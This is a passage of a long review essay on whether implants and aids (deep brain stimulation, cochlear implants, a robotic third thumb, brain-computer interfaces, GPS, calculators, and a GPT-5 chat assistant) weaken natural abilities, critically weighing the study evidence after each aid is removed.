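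Two days is also a short test. *Long-Term Clinical Outcome of Internal Globus Pallidus Deep Brain Stimulation for Dystonia* describes five patients who had used their devices for more than five years and kept their improvement for a median of 18 months after stimulation ended, with a maximum of 43 months. Before the planned stops, doctors did a sham switch-off to check for effects of expectation. But doctors ended stimulation in four of the five cases because the patient had been doing consistently well, so these patients were unusually likely to do well without it.

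Accidental interruptions avoid some of that selection. In *Sustained relief of generalized dystonia despite prolonged interruption of deep brain stimulation*, two patients lost stimulation on one side for three and seven months, and on both sides for two days and two months. Their symptoms only partly returned. In *Longterm Improvement After Cessation of Chronic Deep Brain Stimulation in Acquired Dystonia*, Wolf, Blahak and colleagues (2021) describe a 25-year-old man who stayed better after his battery ran out after six and a half years. They argue that stimulation can change the course of the disease in some patients. But doctors are more likely to publish a surprising recovery than an ordinary relapse, and dystonia can vary without treatment.

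Benefit that lasts after stimulation stops may also be fragile. In *Longterm deep brain stimulation withdrawal*, Ruge, Cif and colleagues (2014) found that some patients' brain activity measurements changed even though their symptoms remained stable. In severe generalised dystonia, suddenly stopping stimulation can cause a medical emergency.

These cases suggest that long-term stimulation does not always make a brain dependent. In some patients, stimulation seems to work more like training, leaving U1 better than U0. These cases do not rule out dependence in Parkinson's disease, where brain cells continue to die and surgeons usually stimulate a different target.

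### Depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and Tourette syndrome

In psychiatric conditions, the evidence points more often to relapse. Foulkes and colleagues quote a participant in a depression trial: "If this turns off, I get sick again. Like, I'm not cured." They also report that symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder rebound and can become worse than before stimulation, citing Vora and colleagues (2012) on batteries that ran out and Ooms and colleagues (2014) on abrupt switching-off.

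A rebound of this kind would be stronger evidence of dependence than anything in Parkinson's disease. Obsessive-compulsive disorder does not involve the same steady loss of brain cells, so hidden progression is a less plausible explanation when symptoms quickly become worse than they were before treatment. But distress at losing an effective treatment could also worsen symptoms, especially in people who had already tried everything else. A sham switch-off like the one in the dystonia study would help to separate this effect from dependence. The length of the rebound would also matter, because a week of worse symptoms would be much weaker evidence against reversibility than a permanent loss.

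Some people stop stimulation after getting better. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) cites a report of doctors removing a stimulator for Tourette syndrome after the patient's tics had resolved. But tics often fade as people grow older, so the stimulation may not have caused all of the improvement.

### Losing control over removal

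A patient may have no say over when a device is switched off, even if anyone can switch it off. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy whom ethicists have called "patient R", received an experimental seizure-predicting implant from the company NeuroVista. Her life improved dramatically, and she came to feel that she and the device had become one. Then the trial ended for financial reasons. She was reluctant to give up the implant, and her husband looked into a second mortgage to pay for it, but she eventually consented to its removal. She said that switching it off was "the beginning of a mourning period". Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), as summarised by Vooijs and colleagues, report confusion, disorientation and anxiety after the removal.

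Her case is good evidence that losing an implant can cause distress, but weaker evidence about what the implant did to her mind. Vooijs and colleagues point out that the studies of such experiences lacked thorough psychological assessment before implantation. Without that assessment, nobody can tell how much of the distress was new, or whether it came from losing the device, renewed uncertainty about seizures, or the way the trial ended.

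Vooijs and colleagues reviewed 100 publications on explantation, the surgical removal of an implant. As reasons for removal, 83% cited medical complications, most often infection, 44% cited hardware faults, and 26% cited a lack of benefit. Only three publications defined explantation, and 44 used the term for events such as battery replacement or reimplantation. Counts of "explanted" patients therefore include both people who lost their treatment and people who only got a new part. Most of the publications came from medical journals, so the percentages reflect what doctors record more than what patients think.

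Some ethicists call removal under pressure "forced explantation". Gilbert and colleagues argue that consent to an implant is not consent to its removal, so doctors need a second consent, and patients can refuse even if the device is infected. In Leggett's case, they go further and suggest that the law might recognise a new "symbiotic" person, whose rights could prevent removal when a sponsor runs out of money. The proposal for a second consent is stronger because it depends only on the patient's right to decide about surgery. A patient with a right to keep the hardware would still need technicians, software and batteries to make it useful.

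Vooijs and colleagues object that discussions of coercion can leave out a doctor's duty to prevent harm. One woman with depression attempted suicide after receiving a stimulator. Her medical team wanted to remove it, but she refused. The opposite request can be just as difficult, as when a patient with Parkinson's disease asks doctors to remove a stimulator even though withdrawal could be fatal.

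In ordinary care, the problem is often the cost of replacing the battery. The review describes two people who had a parkinsonian crisis because they could not afford an emergency replacement. One study put the average cost of removing an infected DBS system at $12,729. Patients in trials are in a worse position, because insurers frequently refuse to pay for maintaining experimental devices. Foulkes and colleagues report that most participants end up living with a deactivated implant. The implant can still become infected, complicate MRI scans and disqualify the person from other trials, so turning it off does not restore the options they had before surgery.

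American courts have offered trial participants little help. In *Abney v. Amgen* (2006), people with Parkinson's disease sued a company that had stopped supplying an experimental drug after a trial. A federal appeals court refused to order Amgen to resume supplying it, finding that the company was not a party to the consent forms and had made the patients no clear promise. Foulkes and colleagues argue that brain implants should be treated differently because they require surgery, are meant to last for life and can leave people worse off when support ends. The distinction is reasonable, but the cases they discuss concerned drugs, and no court has yet adopted it for brain implants.

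Researchers' written plans for care after a trial have improved. In an international survey, 88% of researchers running neural-implant trials had included such plans in their submissions to ethics boards, and 77% had included them in consent agreements. But a plan may not provide any care. Consent forms often tell participants to ask their insurer to cover maintenance, and to pay for it themselves if the insurer refuses.

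Vooijs and colleagues want a standard definition of explantation, psychological assessments before and after both implantation and removal, and consent that continues throughout a trial. Foulkes and colleagues focus on funding and enforcement. They propose that grant applicants budget for care after the trial and disclose their plans in consent forms, and that insurance schemes or public-private partnerships share the costs. They also raise the possibility of new legislation, but leave the details for later work.

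The main objection to a lifelong duty of care is that it could make some trials too expensive to run. But Hansson (2021), whom Vooijs and colleagues cite, argues that researchers must provide continued access for participants who benefit. Some of the cost is predictable. Manufacturers know roughly how long their batteries last, so a sponsor can estimate before the first operation how many replacements each participant will need.

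## Do implanted senses and added limbs displace natural ones?

A device added to the body can impair a natural ability in two ways. Fitting the device can damage tissue, or the brain can adapt to the device and control the natural part less well. In people with brain stimulators, both are hard to distinguish from the effects of the disease being treated. Damage is clearer with cochlear implants, and researchers can look for adaptation in healthy volunteers who use robotic thumbs.

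### Cochlear implants

In a healthy ear, sound sets fluid moving in the cochlea, a spiral tube in the inner ear, where hair cells turn the movement into nerve signals. A cochlear implant bypasses the hair cells. A processor worn outside the head picks up sound and sends a signal to the implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve through an electrode array, a thin string of electrodes inside the cochlea. Many patients still have some natural hearing before the operation, usually at low pitches. The surgeon has to slide the array past the delicate structures that this hearing depends on, and the array can tear them. Inflammation and scarring can do more harm later, and human hair cells do not grow back once they are lost.

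*The influence of CI electrode array design* (2025) found that residual hearing fell significantly immediately after cochlear implant surgery with every type of array, then was fairly stable at five years. Short arrays seemed to preserve the most hearing, but the differences were not statistically significant. In *Longitudinal study of hearing preservation and electrocochleography after cochlear implantation in adults* (Schleich, Galvin and colleagues, 2025), 23.5% of patients had lost all their residual hearing a year after implantation.

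Others lose their remaining natural hearing years later. *Interaural correlation of acoustic hearing preservation following sequential cochlear implantation* (2026) followed people who received an implant in one ear and later in the other. Hearing counted as preserved if a person could detect low-pitched sounds quieter than 85 decibels. This standard is lenient, since ordinary conversation is around 60 decibels.

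| Time after implantation | First ear | Second ear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 91% | 59% |
| 2 years | 82% | – |
| 6 years | 71% | – |
| 10 years | 61% | – |
| 11 years | 49% | – |

After adjustment for age and gender, second ears lost their preserved hearing at 2.79 times the rate of first ears. Each additional year of age at implantation raised the rate by 3.8%, so a patient 20 years older at implantation than another would lose hearing at about twice the rate (1.038²⁰ ≈ 2.1).

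Some surgeons report much lower success. Huang and Lunos (2026), in *Hearing Preservation Rates After Cochlear Implantation Using Soft Surgery Techniques*, analysed ten years of operations designed to be gentle on the cochlea. Hearing survived in 36.4% of cases with a higher dose of steroids around the time of surgery and in 15% with a lower dose. The higher dose's advantage disappeared when they considered several factors together, partly because higher doses were used in later years. Studies differ in which patients they include and how much hearing must survive to count as preserved, which probably explains some of the gap between these rates and the 91% in the table.

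The operation is the obvious cause of a sudden hearing loss, but a loss ten years later could come from scarring around the electrode array, from ageing, or from whatever was damaging the person's hearing before. The patient's other ear, if it has no implant, gives a rough estimate of U*, the hearing the implanted ear would have had by then without the implant. If the implanted ear declines faster, the implant probably caused the difference.

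Natural hearing can survive a cochlear implant. *Long-Term Preservation of High-Frequency Hearing After Cochlear Implantation in a Child* (2026) describes a 14-year-old girl who kept her high-pitched hearing for five years, although her overall hearing preservation declined from complete to partial. Two years after the operation, her word recognition in quiet with the implanted ear was 35 percentage points higher than before.

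Few people have an implant permanently removed. *Long-Term Outcomes Following Cochlear Implantation* (2025) examined 211 implants and found device survival of more than 96% at 10 years and 91% at 20. Surgeons usually replace an implant that fails, so there is little direct evidence about ears left without one. But patients can learn most of what removal would show by taking off the external processor. Tests of residual hearing also measure what the ear does without electrical help (U1).

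A cochlear implant patient with no residual hearing hears nothing through the implanted ear when the processor is off. Removing the electrode array does not restore lost hair cells and could injure whatever still works. The electrical hearing is reversible in Pugh's "full-blooded" sense, but the loss of natural hearing is permanent. The implant may still be worthwhile for someone whose natural hearing was too poor to follow speech.

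### The Third Thumb

The Third Thumb, by the designer Dani Clode, is a 3D-printed robotic digit that sits on the little-finger side of the right palm, opposite the natural thumb. The wearer controls it with pressure sensors under the big toes. Pressing with the right toe pulls the Thumb across the hand, and pressing with the left pulls it up towards the fingers.

In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation*, Kieliba, Clode and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 36 healthy young adults to wear either a working Thumb or one that did not move. Twenty people with the working version and 11 with the static one completed the study. Over five days, everyone practised one-handed tasks, such as building a Jenga tower, in the laboratory for up to two hours a day, and also wore the device elsewhere. The working Thumb was switched on for about three hours a day on average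 and moved for less than half of that time.

Users quickly became better at controlling the Thumb, even blindfolded, and doing simple arithmetic at the same time did not noticeably disrupt them. But people with a static Thumb, who had to do the same tasks with their five natural fingers, did better on most of them, except those in which the Thumb extended the hand's grip and freed the other fingers. After five days, users were mostly learning a new skill rather than replacing an old one.

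People normally bend their fingers together when they grasp something. A sensor glove showed that this shared movement made up less of the hand's motion in the group with the working Thumb. The groups differed from the first day, and the pattern did not change significantly by the last. The glove recorded people while they trained with the device, so the data cannot show how they would move without it.

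A better test of the natural hand measured how much people involuntarily press with their other fingers when they press with one. The groups did not differ significantly. Users of the working Thumb tended to press more with their other fingers when they used their natural thumb (p = 0.08), but Kieliba and colleagues considered this result too ambiguous to interpret.

They also scanned participants' brains before and after the five days, without the device. Participants moved one finger at a time, and the researchers compared the patterns of activity in the sensorimotor cortex, which controls movement and processes touch. After training with the working Thumb, the patterns for different fingers of the right hand had become more alike, while those for the left hand had not. The static group showed no significant change. But the difference between the two groups' changes was not significant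 either (p = 0.16), so the study does not firmly establish that using the Thumb, rather than just wearing it, caused the change.

Twelve users returned for another scan seven to ten days after training. Their finger patterns did not differ significantly from those before training, and in a Bayesian analysis, the data were about three times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the change had at least partly faded. The patterns also did not differ significantly from those at the end of training, and the change during training was itself unclear in this smaller group. The researchers added the follow-up only after seeing preliminary results, when some participants were no longer available.

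A lasting change in the brain would not necessarily make the hand clumsier. Kieliba and colleagues point out that the brain's patterns for different fingers are also more alike in trained pianists than in novices. But an experiment that bound fingers together found that the patterns became more alike and people got worse at telling touches on different fingers apart. Computer simulations of the Thumb produced the same change by making room for a new digit, by increasing inhibition, or by enlarging the areas devoted to individual fingers. The scans alone cannot show which of these happened, or whether it did any harm.

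Later work gives little sign that the device displaces the natural hand. *Developing a Sensory Representation of an Artificial Body Part* (2025) found that the brain represented a robotic digit separately from the natural ones as soon as people wore it. With training, its representation became more like those of the natural digits. Molina-Sanchez and colleagues, in a study first released as *Motor Learning Outside the Body* (2025), trained people for seven days. The participants could transfer their skill to new tasks and postures, and even to a Thumb worn or controlled with a different part of the body, but they still preferred their own hand when given a choice. Controlling the Thumb with the toes mildly affected balance, but this would count as a lost ability only if balance stayed worse after the sensors came off.

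Much more drastic changes to the body can leave the brain's map of it largely intact. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards, and found that the representation of the missing hand persisted. *Pandora's Box*, a short commentary, notes that the researchers did not discuss whether these people had phantom sensations or pain, which might help explain why the map survived. The result makes it less likely that a few days with an extra digit could erase the representation of a hand that is still there and in constant use. It also shows that a preserved brain map is limited evidence of preserved ability, since these people could no longer use the hand it represented.

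### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and converts it into commands for a cursor, a robotic arm or a speech synthesiser. The part that does the conversion is called the decoder. In simplified form, a linear decoder calculates a position x as

x = b + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the firing rate of one neuron, each w is the weight the decoder gives it, and b is a constant. If the weights stay the same, the user can improve only by learning to produce more useful firing rates.

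Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, followed this process in two monkeys. They first recorded motor cortex neurons while each monkey moved a cursor with its arm, and fitted a decoder to those movements. The monkeys then had to move the cursor with brain activity alone. The researchers kept the decoder fixed and recorded the same neurons daily, 15 in one monkey and ten in the other, for up to 19 days.

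At first the cursor wandered, but its paths became straighter and more consistent from day to day. The monkey whose decoder used 15 neurons performed steadily after the eighth day and could control the cursor accurately from the start of each session. Each neuron tends to fire most for one direction of movement, and this preferred direction did not change significantly in 14 of the 15 neurons over the last ten days or so. When the researchers removed three neurons from the decoder, accuracy fell by more than half, so the monkeys were relying on the whole group. The monkeys had formed what Ganguly and Carmena call a "prosthetic motor map".

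The map for brain control seems to coexist with the old one for the arm. The monkeys still used the arm in daily sessions, and the same neurons kept their usual directional preferences during arm movements while developing new ones for brain control. But Ganguly and Carmena used that stability partly to check that they were still recording the same cells, so it is not fully independent evidence. Neuron tuning is also a less direct measure of arm skill than testing whether the monkeys reached as skilfully as before.

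Two further findings support coexistence. According to the review *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* (2013), a monkey that had mastered one decoder could learn a second without getting worse at the first. *Reversible large-scale modification of cortical networks during neuroprosthetic control* (2011) found that learning also changed the wider network, including neurons not directly connected to the cursor, and described those changes as reversible.

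The strongest hint of interference comes from monkeys that had lost an arm long before the study. In *Changes in cortical network connectivity with long-term brain-machine interface exposure* (2017), one of them learned to use an interface with the side of her brain that controlled her remaining arm. Over the first eight sessions, the network on that side lost many of its connections and then became dense again. The researchers speculated that this might have subtly affected the intact arm, but they did not track its movements.

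The long-term evidence in people is mostly about whether the device keeps working. In *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) followed two participants for 1,106 and 871 days. The underlying patterns for imagined reaching stayed stable once the researchers had mathematically aligned the recordings. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* (2025) reports that signals for rest and attempted movement remained distinguishable over a year in five people with paralysis who had electrodes in a blood vessel beside the brain. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) describe an implant for speech and cursor control that has gone from supervised sessions to long-term independent use.

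These results are good news for the users, but they do not show what an implant would do to someone who can move normally. Most people who receive one have severe paralysis, so they have little natural movement for the device to displace. Their condition may also get worse for reasons unrelated to the implant.

Devices that need no surgery allow studies of people who can move. In *TMS-Based Neurofeedback Training of Mental Finger Individuation Induces Neuroplastic Changes* (2025), participants received feedback while they imagined moving individual fingers. The brain patterns for the imagined movements became more distinct, the opposite of the change with the Third Thumb. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists created a Doctor Octopus-inspired brain interface for controlling robotic arms*, describes a system with four small vibrators on the user's arms, each standing for a command. When the user concentrates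 on one, the system can recognise the resulting brainwave. Participants controlled robotic arms this way while balancing a ball on a tray with their own hands. People can therefore use natural and artificial limbs at the same time, but this does not show whether months of use would change the natural ones.

### What comes back after the device is gone?

The loss of residual hearing is structural, and neither rest nor practice will restore dead hair cells. The altered finger patterns from the Third Thumb probably fade at least partly within days of disuse. One would expect some natural abilities to fall between these extremes and return only with retraining, but none of these studies documents a healthy user who had to relearn a natural movement.

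One reason may be that people who wear an extra thumb keep using their natural fingers, both with the device and for the many hours a day without it, so their skill with those fingers is unlikely to decay. A device that took over the work of a healthy hand might have a different effect.

The other reason is that studies of healthy users are very short. *Getting to grips with an extra thumb* (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2024) reports that 596 people tried the Third Thumb at a public exhibition after at most a minute to get used to it. In *Playing the piano with a robotic third thumb* (Shafti, Haar and colleagues, 2021), 12 people trained for about an hour. The main Third Thumb experiments lasted five and seven days, whereas pianists' finger patterns reflect many years of practice, often from childhood. To find out whether long use displaces natural skill, researchers would have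 to follow users for months, then test their bare hands repeatedly in the weeks after they returned the device.

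## Do calculators, search engines and satellite navigation weaken unaided ability?

The studies of robotic thumbs lasted days, but healthy people have used pocket calculators since the 1970s, and search engines and satellite navigation for more than two decades. These aids provide the longest record of what happens to an ordinary mental ability when a device takes over the task. Much of the research measures people while they still have the aid, so the most useful studies are the few that test people after removing it.

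### Satellite navigation

People can find their way without GPS in two ways. They can form a mental map of where landmarks lie in relation to one another, which depends on the hippocampus, a brain region also important for memory. Or they can learn a series of actions, such as turning left at the church, which depends on another region, the caudate nucleus. Following turn-by-turn directions is more like the second method, so heavy GPS users may get less practice at making mental maps.

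Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested this on 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use, then asked the drivers to explore two virtual mazes without it. In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform surrounded by landmarks. Participants saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned that an object was just right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had learned to go left when they saw the pyramids would take the wrong path.

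Drivers with more hours of GPS use did slightly worse on their first attempt at the new pairs (r = −0.22). They also drew poorer maps of the other maze (r = −0.22) and noticed fewer of its landmarks (r = −0.26). A correlation of −0.22 is weak because GPS use statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Heavy users learned both mazes about as quickly as everyone else.

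About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to decline more in map drawing (r = −0.52) and on the second attempt at the new pairs (r = −0.68). With so few people, the second correlation could plausibly be between −0.91 and −0.10, and there was essentially no relationship on the first attempt (r = 0.05). Across both parts of the study, Dahmani and Bohbot report 55 correlations between GPS habits and maze performance. Sixteen were statistically significant, all linking heavier GPS use to worse performance, when chance alone would produce about three. GPS use is therefore probably associated with poorer mental mapping, but the correlations can't show which causes the other.

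People who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot think this is unlikely to explain their results, because drivers' hours of GPS use were unrelated to their self-rated sense of direction. But those ratings did not predict any score in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse on the new pairs. Weaker navigators could therefore have used GPS more without rating themselves as weak.

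Later research has not settled the matter. In *GPS use and navigation ability*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) found that people who used GPS more tended to know their surroundings less well (r = −0.18) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (r = −0.25). GPS use had no clear relationship with success in finding the way (r = 0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.41). They judged 69% of the studies in their wider review to have a moderate or high risk of bias, and they think GPS use and navigation ability probably affect each other.

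Results also differ between individual surveys. Ruginski, Creem-Regehr and colleagues (2019), in *GPS use negatively affects environmental learning through spatial transformation abilities*, linked long-term GPS use to difficulty in mentally rotating objects and imagining other viewpoints, which was in turn linked to poorer learning of new places. But Dolan (2024), in *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities*, reports on a study that found no relationship between reliance on GPS and wayfinding skill.

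### Not learning a route, or losing the ability to learn one

The clearest experimental finding is that people learn less about a route when they follow GPS. In a 2008 experiment that Dahmani and Bohbot describe, Ishikawa and colleagues had three groups walk the same six routes. One group used GPS, another used paper maps, and the third had already walked each route once with a guide. At the end of each route, the GPS group was worse than the third group at pointing back to the start and drawing the route.

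This is a form of never-skilling on a very small scale. The walkers had failed to learn six routes, but they might have learned a seventh well without GPS. To find out whether the ability to learn routes has declined, researchers need to take GPS away and test people somewhere new, which few have done. Eight of the nine wayfinding experiments that Miola and colleagues reviewed tested participants while they were using the aid, which measures A rather than U1.

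The exception was a study by Fajnerová and colleagues (2018), who tested people before and after three months of navigating with GPS in augmented-reality glasses. Their wayfinding did not change significantly. This is the most direct evidence against a loss of ability, but it is weak because participants wore the glasses for only about three hours a week and Miola and colleagues rated the study's risk of bias as high.

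### London taxi drivers

London taxi drivers are the opposite case, because they practise navigation far more than most people. To qualify for a licence, they have to memorise about 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest, known as "the Knowledge". This usually takes three to four years, according to *Acquiring "the Knowledge" of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*. Earlier studies had found that qualified drivers had more grey matter than other people in the back of the hippocampus and less in the front.

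Researchers scanned trainee taxi drivers before and after they studied for the licence, because people with an unusual hippocampus might be more likely to choose the job. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* recounts that the back of the hippocampus grew, but only in trainees who went on to qualify. London bus drivers, who spend as long at the wheel but follow fixed routes, don't have the same pattern. This suggests that learning the city's layout matters more than driving.

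The expertise also seems to weaken another kind of memory. In *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, taxi drivers were better than other people at judging distances between London landmarks but worse at learning pairs of words.

If practice enlarges part of the hippocampus, the gain might fade when the practice ends. Woollett, Spiers and Maguire (2009), in *Talent in the taxi*, found tentative signs of this in a small group of retired taxi drivers. But a smaller hippocampus would not prove that a retired driver had forgotten the streets, just as a preserved brain map of an amputated hand does not mean that the person can still use the hand.

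Evidence from taxi drivers also does not show that GPS shrinks an ordinary motorist's hippocampus, because most motorists never learned anything like the Knowledge. Dahmani and Bohbot did not scan their drivers' brains. In the general population, the link between hippocampus size and navigational ability is unclear, and a study of 90 people found no such link.

### The Google effect

In 2011, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published four experiments on how people remember information they expect to be able to look up. In one, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be saved recalled fewer of them afterwards. In another experiment, participants remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself. Psychologists call this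 pattern the "Google effect", although the participants were not using Google.

In another experiment from the paper, participants answered hard general-knowledge questions and then named the colours in which words were printed. They were slower when the words had to do with computers and search engines, as if the questions had made them think of going online. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* repeated this test and could not confirm the result, which casts doubt on the idea that people automatically think of the internet when they don't know something. This does not affect the separate finding that people remember less of what they expect to be saved.

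Related experiments support that finding. In *Digital amnesia*, people who took screenshots of works of art remembered them substantially worse than people who only looked at them. *The cost of saving* also finds that photos and screenshots impair memory of what they record.

Saving information can also help memory. Storm and Stone (2015) asked people to study a list of words in one computer file and then another list in a second file. People remembered more of the second list if they had been able to save the first. The benefit disappeared when the first list was very short or when saving was unreliable. People who trusted the computer to keep the first list could probably stop holding it in mind, so it interfered less with the second. This kind of cognitive offloading weakens memory for the saved material but improves memory for the new material.

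None of these experiments tests whether years of using search engines weaken memory itself. Within one session, the same person remembers some material well and some badly, depending on whether they expect to need it. To find a lasting loss, researchers would have to give heavy and light users of search engines the same material to learn, with no prospect of looking it up, and rule out other differences between them. *Google effects on memory*, a meta-analytic review, asserts that people now forget information notably faster than before the internet. But Murre and Dros repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment in the age of search engines, and their results give little support to the idea that people generally forget faster now, although they tested only one person.

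### Calculators

Research on calculators is closer to a removal experiment. In a typical study, some classes use calculators in mathematics lessons while others learn the same material without them. If both groups then take a pencil-and-paper test, the difference in their scores estimates U1 − U*. If the first group keeps its calculators for the test, the result mostly shows how much the device helps.

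Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies of calculator use in school. When tested without calculators, average pupils who had used them in lessons did better at computation and problem solving than those who had not. The exception was grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where calculator use harmed computation.

Ellington's *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (2000) updated this work with 53 studies from 1984 to 2000. The table gives some of her results, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that the pupils who had calculators in lessons scored higher, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

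| Skill | Calculators withheld in the test | Calculators allowed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, low-ability pupils | 0.30* | 0.51* |
| Computation, mixed-ability classes | 0.08 | 0.32* |
| Choosing a suitable method for a problem | 0.08 | 0.18* |

In mixed-ability classes, pupils who use calculators lose most of their advantage in computation when the calculator is taken away, and are then about as good at pencil-and-paper arithmetic as pupils who never had one. Low-ability pupils keep more than half of their advantage. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (Roberts, 1980), an early review of 34 studies, also found the largest gains in computation when pupils could use calculators in the test.

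Ellington's results show some signs of harm. High-ability pupils who had used calculators did worse at pencil-and-paper computation (−0.31), though results varied too much between studies for the average to mean much. Graphing calculators, which can plot equations, also reduced computation skill (−0.27). That difference was statistically significant, but adding two studies that found no effect would make it non-significant.

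Ellington also found four results from pencil-and-paper tests given some time after the lessons ended. All four favoured pupils who had not used calculators, by an average of 0.14. The confidence interval ran from −0.39 to 0.11, so the difference could be due to chance, but it deserves more attention than it has had. An immediate test can miss a weakness that appears only after a delay, and anyone who has to do without a calculator later in life will rely on what they remember years after school.

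Most of the studies compared existing classes instead of randomly assigning individual pupils, so differences between teachers or classes could have affected the results. The calculators also supplemented ordinary teaching. In 1982, fewer than 20% of elementary teachers regularly let pupils use calculators in mathematics lessons. The meta-analyses therefore show that schools that still teach arithmetic can introduce calculators without much damage to pupils' skills, but not what would happen if schools stopped teaching it.

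### Technology and ageing

A broader fear is that relying on technology throughout life causes general mental decline, sometimes called "digital dementia". The rival hypothesis, "technological reserve", is that using technology encourages activities that keep the mind healthy. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) tested both ideas by pooling 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50.

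People who used digital technology were less likely to have cognitive impairment, with an odds ratio of 0.42. If 20% of non-users were impaired, about 9.5% of users would be. In studies that followed people over time, users' rate of cognitive decline was 26% lower. The results held when the researchers took account of income, education, health and similar factors. In a later brief, Benge and Scullin (2026) say they also checked the effect of study design, including whether people needed digital technology to take part.

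These results are hard to reconcile with a large epidemic of digital dementia, but they are not good evidence that technology protects the mind. Someone whose memory is starting to fail may give up on a computer or never learn to use a smartphone, and adjusting for income or education does not remove this reverse causation. Following people for years helps, but the studies lasted 6.2 years on average, and dementia can take longer to develop. Selection is also a problem, because people who take up new technology late in life may be more curious, sociable or mentally active in ways the studies did not measure. Benge and Scullin call for research on causation in both directions.

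Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't show that any particular skill has survived. A retired engineer might do well on a memory test but be unable to find the way across town without GPS. The participants were also 69 years old on average when the studies began. They had learned arithmetic before pocket calculators were common and had driven for decades before satellite navigation, so we can learn little from their results about people who grow up with these aids.

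### What the outcome depends on

Three conditions seem to explain much of the difference between these cases. One is whether the person learned the skill before getting the aid. *The Calculator Question* (Cavanagh, 2008) describes a Vanderbilt University study in which the effect of calculators on elementary pupils depended on how well they already knew their multiplication facts. This may also help explain the harm that Hembree and Dessart found in grade 4, when many children are still becoming fluent in arithmetic. Ellington recommends that children up to second grade use calculators only for experiment and recreation.

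The effect on unaided ability also depends on whether the aid replaces the whole skill or only one step. A calculator multiplies two numbers, but the pupil still has to work out which numbers to multiply. Turn-by-turn directions leave a driver with almost no navigation to do. People can use GPS less passively. In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), people who used it to orient themselves did better on a map task but also reported being more dependent on it.

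An aid that replaces only one step can be dangerous if people forget about the other steps. Inuit travellers in northern Canada traditionally navigate by the wind, the stars and patterns in the snow. Dahmani and Bohbot, citing fieldwork by Aporta and Higgs (2005), note that GPS gives the most direct route, which may not be safe, and that relying on it too heavily can be fatal if it breaks down.

The remaining condition is continued practice. Pupils in the calculator studies still did arithmetic by hand. Many GPS users also still navigate for themselves, since people report using it less in places they know and most often to check journey times and traffic. *How is GPS used?* discusses the possibility that people who depend on GPS stop exercising their own ability. If so, the loss would be ordinary skill decay and should be at least partly recoverable. Nobody has tested this by asking heavy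 users to give up GPS for several months and measuring whether their mental maps improve.

No study has varied all three conditions at once, so the pattern is a hypothesis drawn from separate fields. If it holds, the people most at risk are those who never learned a skill, use an aid that performs all of it and have no other occasion to practise. A student with an AI assistant that can write an entire essay might be in this position.

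## How do people perform just after an AI assistant is taken away?

ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so nobody has relied on an AI assistant for decades, as people have on calculators. But researchers can easily run a removal experiment with a chatbot, in which they give one randomly chosen group access, take it away, and then test everyone without it. As in the calculator studies, the difference between the groups' scores estimates U1 − U*.

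### Fractions and reading

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, which progressed from one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, to three. A randomly chosen group had a chat window next to the problems, running OpenAI's GPT-5. The model already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". Then the window disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The session took about 13 minutes.

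While they had the assistant, people solved more problems than the control group and skipped fewer. On the last three problems, which they did without it, they solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

This experiment had a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do basic fractions. But people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. The AI group therefore probably kept many weak participants who would have been excluded from the control group.

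By a rough calculation, excluding the same share of both groups would have removed about 44 more people from the AI group. If none of those 44 had solved any of the final problems, the remaining 141 would have averaged about 75%, and there would be no gap between the groups. This is an extreme case, but the first experiment doesn't rule it out.

The second experiment fixed the flaw. Its 667 participants first tried three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded anyone who got all three wrong. This time the exclusions removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a side panel, which showed worked solutions they had already seen. It disappeared before the test, so losing part of the screen could not explain any difference between the groups. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The gap was still statistically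 significant but had shrunk from 17 percentage points to 6.

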